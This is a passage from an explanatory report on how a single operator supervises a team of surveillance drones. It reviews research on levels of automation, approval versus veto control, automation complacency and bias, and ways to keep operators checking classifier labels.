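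**Do any of the sources disagree?** A combined position can hide a disagreement between its sources. The formula for combining positions calculates the new variance only from the two input variances, regardless of how far apart the estimates are. If drone 2 puts the truck at 400 metres and drone 5 puts it at 600, each give or take 10, the formula returns 500 metres, give or take 7. There may be no vehicle within 90 metres of that point. The matching test would detect the conflict, with d at about 14, but only if the software still applies the test when it merges tracks from different drones.

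With labels, one report that favours a launcher by 4 to 1 and one that favours a truck by 4 to 1 cancel out, and the display returns to 10%, the same figure it would show if no drone had looked at the vehicle. When the reports conflict, though, one of the two drones is wrong, and an operator who can see the separate reports has a reason to open both videos.

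## Dividing decisions between the operator and the automation

An operator can open two videos and compare them only when nothing else needs a decision. How often that happens depends on which decisions the designers have left to the drones. Designers long treated this as a choice between giving a task to a person or to a machine. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a finer scheme that splits a task into four stages. They also cautioned that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

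### Four stages, each automated to its own degree

The stages are gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. On the road watch they might look like this:

| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The operator points each camera | The drones choose where to look and which detections to send |
| Analysing | The operator identifies vehicles from the video | Software labels the vehicles, merges the tracks and predicts where each will go |
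| Deciding | The operator chooses which drone follows the truck | Planning software chooses |
| Acting | The operator flies the drone to the truck | The drone flies there by itself |

Within each stage, control can shift by degrees. At the deciding stage, the software could list the drones that can follow the truck, or recommend drone 4. It could send drone 4 once the operator approves, send it unless the operator objects, or send it without any input from the operator.

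A design can automate one stage heavily and another hardly at all. On the road watch, the filters and fusion software already do most of the gathering and analysing, so the main open question is who decides. But an operator who decides using analysis they didn't do may add very little. If drone 4 labels the truck a launcher and the operator approves a plan to follow it, the operator's decision rests on the software's label. This would still satisfy a requirement that "a human makes every decision", because that requirement covers only one of the four stages.

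### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who no longer do a task themselves are slower to notice that it has gone wrong and slower to repair it, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem. Suppose planning software has been assigning six drones to stretches of road for two hours and then crashes. An operator who had made the assignments would remember that drone 6 has the southern stretch because drone 3's camera is weak, but one who had only watched the software must work out the reasons for all six assignments while the traffic keeps moving.

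There are several likely causes. Skills fade without practice, people check reliable automation less often (complacency), and a display may give less feedback than the controls it replaced. People also take in information more passively when they don't have to act on it.

An operator may also misunderstand what the automation is set to do. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, give the Airbus A320 crash at Strasbourg in 1992 as a possible example. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

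In 1995, Endsley and Kiris varied how much control people kept in a navigation task when an expert system, software that reasons from stored rules, took over part of it. When the expert system failed, people decided more slowly in the conditions where their awareness had been low. They stayed more aware and recovered better with intermediate levels of automation than with full automation.

Onnasch and colleagues later expressed these results as rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A value of −1 would mean that every increase in automation brought a worse result. The correlation was −0.84 for both awareness and performance after the failure, and 0 for workload. People therefore lost awareness as automation increased, but their workload did not consistently fall.

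### What 18 experiments found

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues analyzed 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as higher in degree if it applied to a later stage or reached a higher level within a stage.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
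| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse recovery from automation failures. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Workload also fell with more automation, but the reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

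The drawbacks of automation grew most sharply between the second and third stages, where it begins to choose the action as well as analyse the situation. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, more automation was correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) and worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). Choosing an action seems to make people work through the situation in a way that helps them when they have to take over. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a takeover would matter. They found no medium level of automation without drawbacks.

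The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. It appears to rest on only two experiments, because the other four did not report how people coped after a breakdown. The method also ranked conditions only by whether they differed significantly, so large and small effects counted the same, and small experiments often registered as showing no effect.

Some individual experiments had the opposite result. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), both awareness (+0.60) and workload (+0.80) rose with automation. More automation can give people time to look around, but they may not use that time to check what the software is doing.

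### The objection from the control room

Most participants in those 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the studies used anyone else. Of those four, two found no link between automation and routine performance, one found that performance was much better with automation, and one found that it was much worse. Only one of the four measured recovery after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Three measured awareness, and none found a loss.

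Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, directly challenge the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator used software that guided them through test procedures with varying degrees of automation. The crews' awareness rose as automation increased, and neither their workload nor their handling of a fault changed as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning's talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) lists simulator studies going back to 1997.

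Several of the researchers behind the meta-analysis replied. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The fault was in a valve, and the software that guided the crews kept working.
- The awareness test asked which plant readings were important, and a trained operator may know that without knowing what the readings are.
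- The crews' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop trouble at higher degrees of automation.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and remained sceptical. The disagreement has continued since, though some later work, such as Johnson (2025), treats the trade-off as established.

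The objection about the valve matters most for a drone team. Many of an operator's problems are like the valve fault. A drone gets stuck or loses its satellite signal while the planning software works as designed. The nuclear results suggest that trained people may handle such faults well even with a lot of automation. But the experiment did not test errors by the automation itself, such as labelling a truck as a launcher. Every scenario also involved a valve fault, so the crews probably expected trouble after the first one. They worked in teams of three with no competing tasks, whereas the operator on the road watch works alone and follows several drones.

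The size of the lumberjack effect among professionals is therefore uncertain. Designers can still guard against it by letting the operator choose some of the actions, which has fairly few drawbacks where there is time for it. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports this for weapons. When the computer found and identified the target and the pilot kept control of weapon release, pilots responded faster in a monitoring task than under full automation. The experiment measured how alert the pilots stayed, not whether they would have caught a wrong identification.

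Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether levels help in designing a system. They cite a US aviation report in which several airlines had adopted a strict hierarchy of automation levels and later dropped it. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer on and off in combinations that don't form a hierarchy. In 2014 a chief software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger asked a workshop on drilling automation whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. This criticism seems to apply less to the four stages than to a single hierarchy, since using the stages at least requires a designer to specify which part of the job the software will do.

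### Approval, veto and plays

The designer of a drone team has three main options for dividing decisions between the operator and the software. Under approval, the software proposes an action and waits until the operator agrees. Under a veto, it announces the action and goes ahead unless the operator objects in time. With plays, the operator orders a group manoeuvre and leaves the smaller decisions to the drones.

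If the operator is too busy to respond, drones that need approval for every action will wait, while drones subject only to a veto will act unchecked. A jammed link has the same effect, because neither an approval nor a veto can get through. A veto system should start its countdown only once the request is on the operator's screen, and should cancel the action if the link drops before time runs out.

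Experiments with several drones have produced conflicting results on whether automation should wait for the operator's approval or act unless the operator vetoes it. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews these experiments. In studies by Ruff and colleagues, people supervised up to four drones, and approval gave better performance, awareness and trust than a veto. In Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone experiment, the veto gave the best performance on several measures, but the drones also destroyed more friendly targets. Workload probably explains much of the difference, because approval keeps people involved only until requests arrive faster than they can answer them.

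Operators can also start approving the software's proposals out of habit. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a system in which software proposed attack plans for four to eight armed drones. The proposals were usually right, and operators came to accept them automatically. At higher levels of automation, the drones killed more non-targets.

According to the same review, crews of the US Patriot missile system had about 15 seconds in combat to veto the computer's solution. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the crews lacked training, so more time alone might not have prevented the shootdowns.

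In Playbook, a system built by Miller and colleagues, the operator makes fewer but larger decisions by choosing plays, which are templates for common tasks. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, accept that it worked in experiments but think it may be too limiting for a complex and changing battlefield. If no play fits a situation, such as a bus stopped across the road, the operator has to direct the drones individually, probably when many other things are going wrong. A mistaken play also misdirects the whole group. But by the reasoning of Onnasch and colleagues, an operator who called a play should be better placed to take over than one who let the time for a veto run out, because the first operator chose the action.

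### A time budget for twelve drones

Suppose an operator supervises twelve drones, and each makes a request every 10 minutes. That is 72 requests an hour, or one every 50 seconds on average. If the operator needs 40 seconds to read a request, look at the video and decide, the requests take

72 × 40 s = 2,880 s = 48 minutes

or 80% of every hour. This is already above the 70% at which performance fell in earlier studies, and it leaves 12 minutes an hour for watching the road, talking to other units and thinking.

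When the operator must approve each request, the requests form a queue. If they arrive at random times, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 80 seconds before the operator gets to a request. The check takes another 40 seconds, so a drone waits two minutes on average for an answer. That is tolerable for a change of patrol route, but a truck at 40 km/h travels 1.3 km in that time.

Replacing approval with a 20-second veto would keep drones from queuing for long, but the operator could no longer check anything properly, because a proper check takes 40 seconds. The operator would often have even less than 20 seconds, because checks already take up 80% of the hour.

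The table shows how many requests the operator could check in full with windows of different lengths. The counts are for an operator who does nothing else, takes requests in order, and skips any that would run out of time.

| Veto window | Requests checked in full | Requests per hour that go ahead without a full check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0% | 72 |
| 40 seconds | 56% | 32 |
| 60 seconds | 68% | 23 |
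| 2 minutes | 90% | 7 |

A drone would also wait two minutes on average for approval, so a veto period long enough for the operator to check nearly everything saves little time, at least at this workload.

With a 20-second window, an operator who gave each request a 15-second glance instead of a full check could get through about 83% of them before time ran out. The log would show a person reviewing most of the drones' decisions. In 15 seconds the operator can read "missile launcher, 85%" and see whether the plan looks sensible for a launcher, but probably can't open the video and find out that the load is pipes. An evaluator should therefore compare the window with the time a full check takes, and be wary of figures for how many requests the operator saw.

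Removing two drones would lower the load to 67%, but letting the drones settle more requests themselves works better. If they can safely settle 60 of the 72 requests, such as those to swap places when a battery runs low, the operator handles only the other 12. The operator could then spend two minutes on each important decision, three times as long as before, and the requests would take 24 minutes an hour. That is a load of 40%, half the original.

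The automation can take an action that is easy to reverse, such as moving a camera, without asking the operator. If moving the camera would leave a stretch of road unwatched for a few minutes, it may be enough to give the operator a long window to veto the move. Firing a weapon needs approval because it can't be undone. Sending a "launcher" label to another unit that might fire arguably needs approval too, because the operator can't easily recall the label once others have acted on it.

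Software can also reject some bad plans before anyone sees them. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's system that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Learned models propose actions, a separate rules engine blocks any that break hard limits, and a person approves the consequential ones. On the road watch, such an engine could reject a route that enters a no-fly area or brings two drones too close together. It couldn't catch a plan based on mistaking a truck for a launcher, because its fixed rules don't include the vehicle's true identity. The operator would spend less time on illegal or impossible plans and could spend more on workable plans that are based on a mistake.

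### Letting the division change during a mission

A fixed division will be wrong part of the time, because an idle operator may become overloaded within minutes. *What to Automate* (2013) traces many of automation's unexpected problems to designers who choose the type and level of automation in advance. Adaptive automation changes the division during the mission, usually by giving tasks to the software when the operator's workload is high and returning them when it falls.

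Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested the effect of switching a task back and forth between a person and software. Twenty-four adults had three cockpit tasks on one screen: keeping a target centred, watching four gauges, and balancing fuel between tanks. They did all three by hand for 10 minutes, then software did one of the tasks for 10 minutes, and then they took it back. They went through this sequence four times. A control group of six never had the automation.

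Automating one task generally improved performance on the others, though the benefit faded with practice. People showed no lasting loss when they took a task back, which is encouraging given the out-of-the-loop problem. However, they had been away from the task for only 10 minutes, and control switched on a fixed schedule regardless of workload. The software made occasional small errors while performing a task, and people later reported noticing only 25% to 50% of them, depending on the task.

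In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, measured workload triggered the switches between manual control and automation. Forty novices did an air traffic control task while watching gauges, and their performance on the gauges was used to measure workload. While the automation was on, they did better at air traffic control if it helped to gather information than if it helped to make decisions. They also did better when the computer suggested automation than when it imposed automation.

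Both results suggest that a drone team's software should take over information-gathering tasks first, and ask the operator before doing so. But asking adds to the operator's work when they are already overloaded. A workable compromise might be for the operator to agree before the mission which tasks the software may take over, and for the display to show clearly when it has done so.

It is difficult to decide when the software should take over tasks and when it should return them. Suppose it takes over half of the twelve drones' requests whenever the operator is busy more than 70% of the time. When the operator's load reaches 80%, the software steps in and the load drops to 40%. The drones are still making as many requests as before, so if the software hands its share back because the load is now low, the load returns to 80% and the cycle starts again. The software should therefore estimate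 how busy the operator would be after taking the tasks back, and return them only if that figure is well below the threshold.

Measured workload is also a poor guide to awareness. Drones can wait unnoticed even when the operator has time to spare, as in the four-drone experiment, and a system that responds only to overload would not prevent this. Stress can inflate physical measures of workload, as it did in the OFFSET exercise.

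Adaptive automation is riskiest at the decision stage. Workload is likely to peak when the drones meet an enemy, which is also when labels are most doubtful and mistakes do the most harm. A system that responded to high workload by no longer requiring approval, and firing unless the operator vetoed it, would weaken the check on weapons just when the operator most needs it. It would be safer to let the software take over routes, batteries and camera pointing then, and to keep the rules for firing unchanged.

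Another option is to let the operator adjust the automation. Clare and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two unarmed aircraft, one armed aircraft and a boat. Planning software proposed schedules, which the operator could accept, reject or change. Only the operator could identify targets and approve weapon launches. In one version, the operator could give the planner only one goal at a time. In another, the operator could choose any combination of goals with equal weight.

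When operators could combine goals, they had better awareness and more spare mental capacity, and they changed the planner's goals less often. Mission performance did not differ significantly. On the road watch, an operator might tell the planner to prioritize coverage and battery life over following single vehicles. The planner would then stop proposing to pull drones off their stretches to chase the truck, which could spare the operator dozens of requests. The operator would also know why the drones were staying where they were.

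The planner's score may still leave out things the operator cares about. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study in which six people planned drone missions in advance. The version that did not let people change the planner's priorities produced the best plans, as judged by target value and mission time. But the participants preferred the version that gave them the most control, and interviews showed that they also considered other things, including how much risk they would accept. A trial that scores operators only on the planner's goals will therefore tend to make their interventions look like mistakes.

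## Keeping the operator alert to errors in reliable automation

The operator usually has to catch the software's mistakes, however designers divide the decisions. This gets harder as the software improves. An operator soon learns to check the video from a drone that mislabels one vehicle in five. But if the drone mislabels only one in two hundred, the operator can check its video all morning without finding an error, while other drones need attention.

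### Complacency, bias and the vigilance decrement

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants, and so missing its failures. For example, an operator might stop opening the video to check the system's labels because they have all been right for a week. Whether this is complacency depends on how common and how serious the errors are.

Automation bias means acting on wrong automated advice (an error of commission) or failing to act because the automation gave no warning (an error of omission). An operator who sends two drones after a truck because the software wrongly labelled it "launcher" makes an error of commission. An operator who sees a truck stop beside a patrol's route but ignores it because no alert came makes an error of omission.

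Complacency often leads to bias, but bias can also occur without it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) points out that people sometimes favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it. An operator may open the video, see something that looks like pipes, and still accept the label because the software is usually right, in which case opening the video more often would not help.

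The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection over a long watch, and it occurs even without automation. Someone watching raw video for lorries will tend to miss more of them, or notice them later, as the hours pass. Researchers used to attribute this to boredom and low arousal, but according to Grier (2003), people rate such tasks as mentally demanding as well as tedious, so even a quiet shift can tire an operator.

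These problems need different remedies. A break helps a tired observer, but a rested operator with six other tasks may still leave labels unchecked.

### Monitoring alone and monitoring alongside other tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people took part in two experiments on a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, participants simultaneously kept a target centred with a joystick, managed fuel by hand, and supervised software that monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The software missed some faults, which participants had to notice and correct themselves.

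The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants through four 30-minute sessions, either high (it caught 14 of every 16 faults) or low (9 of 16). For the others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants with variable reliability detected 82% of the faults that the software missed, compared with 33% for those with constant reliability. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes with the automation.

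Both arrangements averaged about 72% reliability, so the number of failures doesn't explain the difference. High reliability alone doesn't explain it either, since half of the constant group had software that missed seven of every 16 faults throughout. People seem to settle early on how much to check and to stop adjusting when the software's behaviour never changes.

The second experiment removed the steering and fuel tasks but kept the same gauges and automation. With only the gauges to watch, participants detected nearly every failure, whether the automation's reliability was constant or not.

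Software that fails several times in ten minutes is hardly reliable by the standards of a fielded system, so Molloy and Parasuraman tested a single failure in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). Participants had a simple monitoring task, a complex one, or the complex one together with other tasks. The failure came in either the first or the last ten minutes of a 30-minute session.

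People detected the failure equally well early and late in the session when they did only the complex task. When other tasks were added, fewer people caught it late. Detection also declined with the simple task alone, which looks more like the ordinary vigilance decrement because nothing else drew attention away. Both declines appeared within half an hour.

### A study that found no complacency

An earlier experiment found almost no effect. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch 16 simulated aircraft for two hours. The students looked for two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path, and for altitude readings that had turned into a row of Xs. Half the students had software that announced the matching altitudes. The software missed two of the 24 cases, one in the first half hour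 and one near the end.

Students with the software noticed 35 of the 40 cases it missed (two for each of 20 people), and those without it noticed 36 of the same 40. Students with the software took longer to notice its first failure, 28 seconds instead of 14, but the difference had nearly disappeared by the second failure.

All the misses came in the last half hour, so 15 of the 20 students with the software caught the late case, compared with 16 of the 20 without it. Groups of 20 are too small to rule out a moderate effect, but a drop as large as the one from 82% to 33% would probably have shown.

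Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students tried hard because their instructions made them the backup to the computer. The display may have mattered as much. Everyone had to scan the aircraft for Xs, which appeared exactly where the altitudes did, so the students with software had another reason to keep looking at the right part of the screen. As in the gauges-only experiment of 1993, the students had no joystick to hold or fuel to balance, and the two results agree.

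The students who worked without help showed a vigilance decrement. They took an average of 19.8 seconds to notice matching altitudes in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. Their time to notice the Xs, which stood out at a glance, did not change. On a long road watch, an operator may therefore keep responding promptly to flashing alerts while getting slower at anything that requires comparing two tracks.

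### Where the attention goes

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of this research, explains both complacency and bias by how people distribute their attention. When several tasks compete, people shift attention from the automated one to those they must do themselves. In the 1993 experiment, the target drifted as soon as a participant stopped steering, but leaving a gauge unwatched usually did no harm because the software usually dealt with it.

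Each time a person skips a check and nothing goes wrong, the next check seems less necessary. Parasuraman and Manzey found this effect in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it. For example, Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers in 2005 and found that when a conflict-detection aid proved unreliable, the controllers were worse at detecting a particular conflict with the aid than without it.

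Supervising many vehicles creates nearly all of these conditions. Twelve drones produce a steady flow of requests about routes, batteries and lost links, which stay open until the operator deals with them. The software's labels appear on the map without any action by the operator, so checking them is the easiest work to postpone. An operator who leaves a truck labelled as a launcher may never discover the error, whereas a pilot who neglects a gauge may hear the engine falter. If the error goes undiscovered, the operator will remember the episode, if at all, as another case in which the software caused no trouble.

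Unlike an operator who is out of the loop, a complacent one may be perfectly able to identify the truck and simply never look.

### When sparse checking is sensible

Calling an operator complacent may be unfair. Singh, Tiwari and Singh define automation-induced complacency as an "inability to detect an automation malfunction", which makes anyone who misses a failure complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this reasoning in 2000, writing that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations). If failures are rare and other work is urgent, a sensible operator will rarely check the automation and so will miss some failures.

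A simple model shows how seldom. Suppose errors arise at random at a rate of λ an hour, each does harm c for every hour it goes unnoticed, and each check costs k in neglected work. If the operator checks every T hours, an error lasts T/2 on average before the operator sees it. The total cost per hour is

k/T + λ·c·T/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2k / (λ·c))

If the error rate falls to a hundredth, the best interval between checks becomes ten times as long. If checking every two minutes was best when the software made ten errors an hour, checking every 20 minutes is best when it makes one error in ten hours. But if a mislabelled vehicle stays in view for only five minutes, an operator who checks every 20 minutes will catch only a quarter of such errors in time.

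An operator can miss a failure even when checking often enough. To show that the operator checked too little, an investigator needs a standard for how often they should have checked, based on the automation's error rate, the harm an error could do and the operator's other work at the time. The investigator also needs a record of what the operator looked at, from eye tracking or logs of which videos they opened. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared the information people looked up before accepting a diagnostic aid's advice with the information needed to verify it, and found that people often looked up too little.

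An operator who has weighed the risks will open more videos when cloud comes in or when a label could lead to an attack, so one who always opens the same few probably hasn't weighed them. The 1993 results suggest that at least some participants hadn't, because rarely checking software that misses seven faults in 16 is hard to defend. Rare checks are easier to defend when the classifier is good, and a commander who wants frequent checks of a system that is nearly always right has to provide the time for them.

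### Ten errors in 2,000 labels

Suppose the road-watch drones label 2,000 vehicles in a shift and get 10 wrong, an accuracy of 99.5%. If the operator catches 82% of the errors, about 2 go unnoticed, and if the operator catches 33%, about 7 do. Even at the 82% rate, the operator would catch all 10 errors in only about one shift in seven (0.82¹⁰ ≈ 14%).

A more accurate classifier could leave more errors unnoticed. Suppose an update cuts the errors from 10 to 5 a shift, but the operator, who now sees steady performance, catches only 33% of them instead of 82%. About 3.4 errors a shift then go unnoticed, up from 1.8. The update would have to cut the errors to fewer than 3 a shift to prevent that increase. A buyer who measures only the classifier's accuracy would record an improvement even if more errors went unnoticed.

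These detection rates come from a laboratory, and there are several reasons not to expect exactly the same ones in the field:

- The 1993 software failed between two and seven times in ten minutes. Wrong labels on the road watch come about once an hour in a ten-hour shift, and people tend to find rare targets harder to spot.
- A gauge is plainly in or out of range. A tarpaulin seen from the front at two kilometres may give even an attentive operator nothing to notice.
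- The laboratory automation failed by doing nothing, whereas a wrong label gives the operator a false answer that can affect how they see the video.
- Trained crews have more to lose than volunteers. They also work longer and under more stress.

Most of these differences suggest that an operator would catch fewer errors than in the laboratory. However, an operator can concentrate on the few labels that matter. If 1,950 of the vehicles are ordinary cars that nobody will act on, missing a van labelled as a car does no harm. A planner should therefore treat 82% and 33% as evidence that conditions make a large difference, and measure the actual rates with the system and operators in question.

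### AI advice in military identification tasks

Newer studies look at AI advice instead of gauges. The largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022, before most people had used chatbots. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, right or wrong at random, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

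How often people switched after AI advice depended on their background in AI, a score combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% in the middle of the scale, and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attributed this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Participants also switched more often when the image was harder and they had less time.

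The curve is modest, and it measures reliance rather than error, because switching to correct advice counted the same as switching to wrong advice. There is also little data at the top of the scale, as only 25 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%.

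Those percentages include rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. They estimated that the advice changed cadets' minds in 8.3% of these rounds, still much less often than the 18.2% for the public.

The reason for the cadets' advantage is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may be responsible, but the AI background score did not predict who followed wrong advice after they adjusted for other factors. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, barely more than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their answer. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the groups,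 though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The surveys were also three years apart, and AI changed a great deal in between.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make undue distrust of AI much more common than undue trust. That figure is probably far too high. The analysis covers 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the estimated total of their easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. A cadet who first answered correctly and then received correct advice had no reason to switch, but would count as having rejected it.

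Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still being tested. The description had no bearing on the advice's accuracy, because the experiment made the advice right or wrong at random. A supplier's claim that a classifier is thoroughly tested may likewise make operators rely on it more, even if the tests never included cloud or an unfamiliar viewing angle.

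Neither survey provides much evidence about complacency on a drone team. Participants had one aircraft to identify and no other task, they had just looked at the picture, and they received advice whether they wanted it or not. The surveys could not detect errors of omission. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* ranks automation bias as the chief danger when people and military AI work together. That may be right, but the direct evidence from military samples comes largely from cadets identifying pictures of aircraft.

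### Making time to check

If people stop checking because other tasks compete for their attention, the most direct remedy is to remove some of those tasks, for instance by letting the drones handle routine requests themselves. The near-perfect detection in the gauges-only experiment suggests that this could help a great deal, provided operators spend the time saved on checking rather than on supervising more drones.

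Another way is to hand the automated task back to the operator now and then. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with the same kind of flight simulation. Participants took over the engine gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment, either regardless of their performance or only if they had been monitoring poorly. Both versions improved their detection of later failures. On the road watch, the software could hide its labels on a quiet stretch of road for ten minutes in each quiet hour and have the operator identify the vehicles there. This would also help maintain the operator's identification skills.

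### Training and seeded failures

A 2023 political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also recommend training, along with changes to design and procedures. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the experiments up to 2010 that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias.

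The content of the training probably matters more than whether operators receive any. In the 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues, participants who encountered rare failures of the diagnostic aid during training later verified its advice more thoroughly than those who had not. A trainee who sends a drone to a reported launcher and finds a load of pipes learns something they wouldn't learn from a slide about automation bias. The training should also show where the classifier tends to fail, such as on front views and in heavy cloud, so that operators know which labels to check instead of spreading their attention over all 2,000.

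The effect of such training will fade if the operator then works for weeks without seeing an error. Seeded failures, which are wrong labels that the system inserts on purpose, can maintain it. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff inspect. If the system replaces 40 correct labels with wrong ones during the shift, the operator faces 50 errors in 2,000 labels, or one in 40 instead of one in 200, and has a reason to keep checking.

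Handling the 40 planted errors at 30 seconds each takes 20 minutes of the shift. Four out of five errors the operator finds will be fake, which could make the real ones seem less serious. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or operators will learn to tell them apart. The largest risk is that someone acts on a planted error. A false "launcher" label must stay on the operator's display and never enter a drone's world model or reach another unit. The software should reveal that the label is false as soon as the operator responds or tries to act on it, and should stop planting errors when the drones are in contact with an enemy. With those limits, seeding seems worth trying on long, uneventful watches. It deliberately recreates an effect that variable reliability had by accident in 1993.

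### Accountability and rotation

Making people answer for their decisions can reduce automation bias. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. What people are accountable for therefore matters. A unit that praises operators for the number of targets they process gives them a reason to accept the system's labels quickly.

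Accountability doesn't help, however, when an operator has too little time, such as 15 seconds for a check that takes 40. Kahn and colleagues also note that if standing procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who set them are at fault. Punishing the operator would then leave the cause in place, and might teach others to reject good advice to protect themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as an example of wrongly rejected advice, since by their account the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner and the crew overrode it.

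Rotating operators works well against the vigilance decrement, since a fresh observer detects more than a tired one. It is less suited to complacency, which appeared after about 20 minutes in the 1993 experiment, because changing operators that often would mean constant handovers. If a new operator needs five minutes to learn where twelve drones are and what they are doing, the operator is poorly informed for a quarter of each 20-minute shift. The new operator also has the same competing tasks and the same reliable labels.

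Rotating duties within a crew may work better. Where two people share a team of drones, one can handle requests while the other only checks labels, and they can swap every half hour. Both already know the situation, so the swap causes little disruption. The person checking also has only one task, monitoring, and people detected nearly everything under that condition. The drawback is that this takes two people, while one-to-many control is meant to reduce the number of operators.

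### Judging before seeing the label

An operator who sees the software's label "missile launcher, 85%" before looking at the truck is likely to look for a launcher. The system can instead show the video first, ask the operator to identify the vehicle, and then reveal the label. The operator and the software are then less likely to make the same error, and a disagreement between them becomes a useful warning.

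Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. Their 199 participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they saw the advice with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti similarly found that the best designs get people to verify the output independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

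In both aircraft surveys, participants answered before they saw the advice, which may be one reason so few changed their minds when the advice was wrong. Neither survey included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much the order helped. Answering first doesn't remove bias, though, since some people gave up a correct answer when the software disagreed. The display should therefore keep the operator's first answer visible beside the software's label and, when the two differ, prompt a second look from another angle instead of asking the operator to choose between them.

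An operator cannot do this for every vehicle, because 2,000 labels at 40 seconds each would take about 22 hours. But if only 20 labels in a shift could lead to an attack or go to another unit that might fire, judging those first would take about 13 minutes. The software would still have to pick the 20, so it would leave out a launcher that it had mislabelled as a truck.

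## Showing what the machines believe and what has changed

An operator can judge the video first for perhaps 20 vehicles in a shift. For the rest, the operator depends on the display, and a map shows where a drone is without showing why it went there. If drone 4 leaves its stretch of road, its symbol slides south and the operator has five questions:

- What is it doing? It is following a truck.
- What does it take the situation to be? Its world model contains a missile launcher leaving the area.
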